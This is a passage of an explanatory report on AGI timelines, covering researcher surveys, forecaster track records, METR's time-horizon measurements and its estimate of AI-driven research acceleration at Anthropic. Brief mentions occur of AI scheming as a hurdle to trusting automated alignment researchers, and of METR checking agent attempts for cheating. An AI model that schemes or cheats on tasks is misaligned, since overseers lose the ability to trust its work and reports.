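If this plan is right, the most useful human research is whatever automated researchers will need but can't easily provide for themselves. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to evaluating them, as do Wen and colleagues. Agents can't work on a fault that nobody has measured, and Chen and colleagues note that some of the most dangerous faults may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also worry that some will appear only when a model works by itself for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than the half-hour training runs they used, and alignment could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is quicker.

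Work on checking is a strong candidate for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project and testing whether they can continue it as well as people did. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, try to find them. To reduce the number of papers people have to check, they would have an agent condense a large literature into a few new studies, and score it on how well another agent could predict the rest of the literature from them.

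Carlsmith warns that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from. Researchers could help by keeping fuller records, including the failed attempts they normally leave out of papers. A company also needs to make progress on Hobbhahn's priorities, especially readable reasoning and a better understanding of scheming, before it can trust its first automated researchers.

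Hobbhahn also wondered whether people should stop running experiments and write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later. The evidence so far is discouraging, at least for problems with a clear score. In a study by Chen and colleagues, 30 groups of agents that started from a human-written idea did no better than 30 groups that chose their own. In the earlier experiment, vague and varied starting points helped, but a list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance made the agents do much worse. People may have more to offer where the problem is less defined. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied agents creating new benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

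Tuning training methods against existing benchmarks looks like the easiest work to leave to AI. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour to do it, and an agent cost about $4.

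## What surveys and forecasters expect, and how accurate they have been

All four views depend partly on when AGI will arrive, but nobody can yet check most forecasts of it. The next best evidence is what well-informed people expect and how well they have predicted smaller advances in AI. Over the past two years, AI has improved faster than most of them expected.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all from people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone from six such venues whose address they could find, and offered to pay them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate as 15%.

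Grace and colleagues calculated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 from the first survey's answers, by 2060 from the second's and by 2047 from the third's. The date moved only one year earlier in the six years between the first two surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the fifteen months before the third. ChatGPT came out during those fifteen months, and 80,000 Hours concludes that it surprised AI researchers as much as everyone else.

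Researchers' forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a separate 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. Researchers who had not taken part in 2016 gave 2060.

The form of the question affects forecasts at least as much as the year in which it is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the dates by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the chance of HLMI by each. They fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Although both forms ask for the same information, in 2023 respondents asked for dates put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years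 away, in about 2057. That gap is larger than the shift in forecasts that followed ChatGPT's release.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. The 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023, but in all three surveys it was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI. The 774 people who answered this question in 2023 had first named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which probably led them to choose a later date for all jobs.

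It isn't clear whether the question about tasks or the one about occupations better reflects what researchers believe. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers to both and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range is a fairer summary of the survey than the single year 2047.

Some critics think the people who reply don't represent the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. His complaint applies more to the questions about extinction than to the forecast dates. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and expected HLMI sooner, so the forecast date might have been slightly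 earlier if everyone had answered.

A more serious problem is that expertise in AI research doesn't necessarily make the respondents good at forecasting it. 80,000 Hours notes that respondents in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, but it could arguably do so in 2023. The median respondent in 2023 gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, whereas Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to come close to that ability in 2027.

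The newest survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in late 2024, produced the largest error so far. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes it in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The median respondent thought AI would take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

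### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on past questions, mostly in geopolitics). In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen, if ever.

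The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers to a question that defined AGI as a commercially available system meeting two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and chose 2050 as the middle date, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and chose 2047.

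These dates assume that the panel does agree at some point this century. If we multiply by the 80% chance that it does, the experts' forecast becomes about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The institute has had trouble before with questions about what the panel will say. In an earlier survey, it asked what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected its report after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario and still be almost certain that progress won't be rapid. The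 AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability, but half the panel might not recognise an AGI until several years after it first exists.

In February 2026, Metaculus users collectively forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours notes that the median forecast was 50 years away as recently as 2020, but that both the 25% and 50% dates had moved two years later over the year before February 2026. Metaculus's definition of AGI requires robotic skills and LEAP's does not, so Metaculus users would presumably give earlier dates for AGI as LEAP defines it.

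The leaders of AI companies expect AGI sooner still. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. His co-founder Shane Legg forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported that he put the chance before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

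| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 40% by 2047 |
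| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Four-part test that includes robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Typical human cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain only a minor part of this spread. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require physical work and allows the system to cost five times as much as a person, so AGI should arrive before HLMI. But the LEAP experts' overall 50% date is about ten years later than the date from Grace's survey. The LEAP panel answered before AI's mathematical results of September and October 2026, and some of its members would probably give earlier dates now.

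### How earlier forecasts turned out

In an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, but they were an unusual group, since half expected HLMI by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for five benchmarks, or standard tests, with the results.

| Benchmark | What AI has to do | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
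|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters predicted the test scores well, especially given how quickly some of them had to rise. They were less accurate on questions that weren't about test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

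Todd's October 2026 scoring covers more groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the LEAP panel predicted. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025, as the 421 forecasters had predicted months before his forecast, and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90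 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

He attributes his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as the natural continuation of a rise from 2% to 4%, though on a doubling trend a score of 10% would be followed by 20%.

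Even very good forecasters have made similar errors. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third among the 421. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon any AI would have by the end of the year. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI can complete half the time. The best model then managed about five hours, and the trend since 2019 suggested a little under 20 by year-end. Cotra forecast 24 and thought anything above about 40 unlikely. In February METR measured about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low, and guessed more than 100 hours instead. She warns that the 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours, because METR has few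 tasks that take people that long.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, although many readers in 2025 had expected it to be wrong by far more. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress was moving at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, which they raised to about 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%, citing a later update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than Lifland and Kokotajlo had thought. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

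Progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted speed would delay the events in *AI 2027* by less than two years. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought companies could not keep adding computing power and staff so quickly.

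Some optimistic predictions have failed outright. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent ones, and by September it had settled five and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
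- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The ledger's editors choose the "loudest" predictions, so a low score is not surprising, and some verdicts depend on who is judging. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also predicted that AI would work more like an employee in 2025, and they rated that prediction fairly accurate.

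Still, three of the four failures were about people handing over work to AI, and the success was about an exam. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this pattern, since they think organisations change more slowly than models improve. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. But Epoch AI calculates that the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even keen believers in near-term AGI expected, so customers must have found AI useful enough to pay for.

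### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

Epoch AI split the 421 forecasters into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, and found that both groups had predicted 2025 about equally well. The group that expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted higher scores, but a year of fast progress gave them no clear advantage.

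Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly on how well a high score predicts performance on real work. On RE-Bench, an AI gets a well-defined problem and quick feedback, whereas a researcher at an AI company has to deal with millions of lines of code and many experiments at once. If Erdil is right, someone could predict every benchmark score perfectly and still be wrong about AGI by decades.

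Forecasters with strong records on other subjects also disagree. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, another group with an excellent record, gave about 28% by 2030, using the same definition. Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely, and they answered after ChatGPT came out. 80,000 Hours sees their closer study as both a strength and a weakness, since they chose to study AI because they thought it mattered.

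The many forecasts are also less independent than they seem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compared the published forecasts of well-known researchers and forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 many moved later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier again. They were partly, and reasonably, responding to the same new models, but they also read one another.

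When forecasters share information, adding more of them soon does little to improve the accuracy of their average forecast. If the errors of N equally good forecasters have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 2,778 forecasters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A survey of that size gives a precise estimate of what AI researchers think, but their average forecast isn't much more likely to be right than one from a much smaller survey.

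Todd's list of underestimates has the same weakness. If most forecasters doubted that the faster trend would continue, that one mistake could explain why they were wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue. The list would then provide only a few independent pieces of evidence instead of a dozen. The list also covers only about eighteen months, in which the people who expected faster progress happened to be right. If progress had slowed in 2025, the AI Digest's forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

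The people who grade these forecasts also belong to a small circle. Epoch AI wrote its analysis with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, which had run the survey. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and Todd graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. They have been open about their mistakes, and their numbers are mostly public, but they chose which predictions to count and how to average them. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65%, for example, would have been 75% if they had weighted every prediction equally instead of averaging by category.

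### How far to trust company leaders

Company leaders have the best recent record in Todd's scoring, but they also have the strongest reason to exaggerate, because predicting that AGI is near helps them raise money and hire staff. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they talk about the technology's benefits, and the same suspicion applies to their predicted dates. He thought that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026. With a few weeks of 2026 left, AI has reached that level in mathematics but not in most fields.

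Staff at AI companies know things that outsiders do not, because they see models months before release. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company staff that automated research would lead to explosive growth. Either the company staff had seen better evidence, or people who believe in explosive growth are more likely to join AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep their most advanced coding and research systems increasingly to themselves. If that happens, outsiders will be forecasting from older models, and the leaders' claims will become harder to check as their advantage grows.

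Self-interest doesn't explain every early forecast. In 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, Legg already put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He had a company to promote even then, but he has kept the same date for fifteen years while his incentives changed a good deal.

A reader could correct for the leaders' optimism instead of ignoring them. Todd's rule of thumb is to multiply the waiting times they predict by one to three. Hassabis's two to three years would then become two to nine, or late 2028 to 2035, a range that includes Metaculus's 50% date. But Todd derived the rule from predictions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it works over several years. Musk's prediction also shows that the rule doesn't cover everyone.

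LEAP's superforecasters have already corrected their forecasts. Their answers to a question about AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts' between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and their date for AGI is now slightly earlier than the experts'. Anyone who moves the superforecasters' dates several years earlier because their 2025 forecasts were too slow may be correcting the same error twice.

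### What would settle whom to trust

The arrival of AGI would be strong evidence about which forecasters to trust, though it would come late, and AGI's failure to arrive by a given date would be weaker evidence. Suppose someone now finds two forecasters equally credible. The first gives minimal AGI a 65% chance before 2028, as Legg does, and the second gives it 5%. If it arrives by then, the odds become 13 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster. If it doesn't, they become only about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the second, because the first had allowed a 35% chance of a longer wait.

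A deliberate pause would make even that test unreliable, because the forecast might have been right about what would have happened without the pause. Sarma and colleagues include among the general problems of forecasting AGI the fact that forecasts can change what they predict. A prediction that AGI is near may attract investment that brings it nearer, or lead governments to delay it.

Earlier milestones would be more useful, as long as forecasters disagree about them. LEAP asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a score of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The superforecasters and experts had expected about three and a half hours by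 the end of the year. The outcome will soon show which group understands the trend best, but it won't settle the argument between Lifland and Erdil, who disagree about what such scores mean.

To test that disagreement, forecasters would have to predict how much real work AI will do. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider a long timeline if an AI completes multi-week software projects without help, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Someone like Erdil could say in advance whether either event would change his mind, and someone like Lifland could say how long he would have to wait without seeing either before changing his. An independent group would then need to judge the results, using definitions both sides accepted beforehand. AI companies hold most of the evidence about automated research, and Sarma and colleagues want them to start recording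 it in a standard form now, so that they could share it if governments or rival companies needed to make comparisons.

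## What measured progress says about how close general systems are

Forecasters who disagree about AGI mostly look at the same few measurements. The best known is METR's time horizon, which converts scores on a set of tests into a length of human working time. Since November 2026, they have also had METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research inside Anthropic, and several of the shortest timelines now depend on that estimate.

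### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) explained that METR chose to measure task length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than doing any single step. To time each task, METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to do it, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.

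If t is the time an expert needs and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success and b sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

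An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts eight hours; agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon may still not be able to do half of an experienced employee's daily work, because METR's experts start each task without background knowledge of the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would, and a computer can mark the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that success varies even among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

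### One extrapolation, worked through

If the horizon doubles every d days, it takes d × log₂(H/H₀) days to grow from H₀ to H. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long, so reaching it would take just under five doublings. The date depends on the doubling time used, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three.

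| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working week (40 hours) | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to just over 12, which shifts the dates by about nine months at the middle doubling time. The choice of doubling time shifts the last column by seventeen months. The calculation also doesn't establish that a system with a one-month horizon is an AGI. That is a separate judgment, and most of the argument is about whether it is justified.

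### Why the horizon has become hard to read

The slowest of the three trends has already failed. METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubled about every 3.6 months.

But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that it is also becoming more difficult to measure how good models are at the skills AI research needs. One difficulty is that METR was running out of hard tasks. From May it had warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable, because the best models could do nearly everything in the set. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them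 and relied on estimates for the rest. The new set includes much longer tasks, so a figure of one week is more meaningful than it would have been in the spring, but few people will ever do a month-long task so that METR can time them.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these estimates matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less secure. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger experts, which he could not check. If so, the doubling time could be wrong too.

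A deeper difficulty is that models are much better at some kinds of task than at others of the same length. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's own researchers marked. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a clear right answer, and no single number describes how models perform on other tasks.

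The companies' internal figures are consistent with this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's real research, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds that those extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

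Part of that gap arises because a researcher who knows the company's code needs less time for a job than METR's newcomers would, so the same job counts as shorter. But this is unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Whether the gap is growing matters more for timelines. If it stayed at 33, real research would be about five doublings behind the benchmark, which is only eighteen months at the present rate. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will lengthen every month and the benchmark will become a steadily worse guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

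### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Tests of public models can't show what a company is achieving with models it hasn't released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to find out whether progress there had sped up, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free in the work.

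METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was not confident in the exact number and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

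Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models made that conclusion untenable.

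METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. METR does not think AI can yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon could. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

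Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the missing material could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, its details of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. The public can debate the figure of 1.9 but doesn't have the evidence to check the 80%.

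There are reasons to be cautious about METR's findings. METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions might cost it access in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Halfway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. But METR was willing to contradict Anthropic. It said the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

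The larger limitation is that the result concerns "well-specified tasks". An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, so companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on them. Anthropic's index also relies on such tasks, so the rate of progress could have doubled on them and changed much less on others.

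### Cotra's arithmetic

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI makes a company progress twice as fast, its researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

She begins by dividing progress into two parts. A company can train a model with more computing power, or it can find better algorithms, which let it get more out of the same computing power. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute", so their growth rates add. Let a be the usual growth rate of algorithms and c that of computing power. If AI doubles the total but computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve m times as fast, where

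m·a + c = 2(a + c), so m = 2 + c/a

If computing power normally contributes as much as algorithms, m is 3, and if it contributes half as much, m is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. This step assumes that training compute did not start growing faster, because algorithms would then account for less of the speed-up. METR says it can rule out such a change in compute growth. The step also assumes that a doubled rate of progress on the benchmark index means effective compute is growing twice as fast. If Anthropic has simply become better at training for benchmarks, that assumption is wrong and so is the estimate of m.

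Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to Lˢ × E¹⁻ˢ, where L is labour, E is computing power for experiments and s is the importance of labour. This is the Cobb-Douglas function that economists use for combining labour and capital. If the two matter equally, s is a half, and making discoveries m times as fast with the same computing power takes m² times as much labour. Making them two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

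The answer is very sensitive to s, as the following figures from the same formula show.

| Importance of labour (s) | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | Uplift needed for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If some ideas have to be tried at full scale, then past some point no amount of labour would double the rate, and that would be a reason to doubt either the doubling or AI's role in it. But AI might also help researchers choose more informative experiments, which would have the same effect as more computing power. The labour uplift could then be smaller than Cotra's figure.

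Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. The easier discoveries come first, so a company that makes progress twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. Before AI helped much, Anthropic could offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. The pace of hiring has not doubled, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at the new rate. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months. If new ideas have not become noticeably harder to find in so short a time, the estimate stays at 4 to 9.

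A tenfold uplift is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people on a larger staff get in each other's way and have to explain things to one another. Cotra compares the uplift to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and typing for every day that passes outside.

Because the second step squares its input, the calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If the lower figure of 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI made overall progress 1.32 times as fast. The same steps give algorithms improving about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, and a labour uplift of 2.2 to 2.7 before diminishing returns. So the published evidence is compatible with researchers working two or three times as fast as before, or ten times as fast.

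Other estimates span the same range. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he inferred an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree even with that. When people at Anthropic claimed a fourfold uplift from Mythos in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the claim very unlikely to be true and said that a real fourfold uplift would radically shorten the author's timelines.

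If Cotra is roughly right, the feedback has already begun. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when progress runs at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. She calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation.

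### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has moved the dates in its published forecasts both earlier and later. The milestones also changed, so the table shows which one each date refers to.

| Date of forecast | Whose forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2030 |
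| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | SAR | During 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | TED-AI | Around the start of 2028 |

The last entry comes from the group's estimates of a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. Over nineteen months, the group's forecast date changed direction twice but never moved by more than about three years, and it is now close to where Kokotajlo started.

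In November Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive. One of the simplest extrapolates AI's research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments. They estimate how far AI's taste is from that of the best human researchers and assume that it keeps improving at the recent rate. On that assumption, AI matches the best researchers in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the parameters. A SAR will come sooner if AI research continues to speed up, and later if taste improves more slowly than the benchmarks used to estimate the recent rate.

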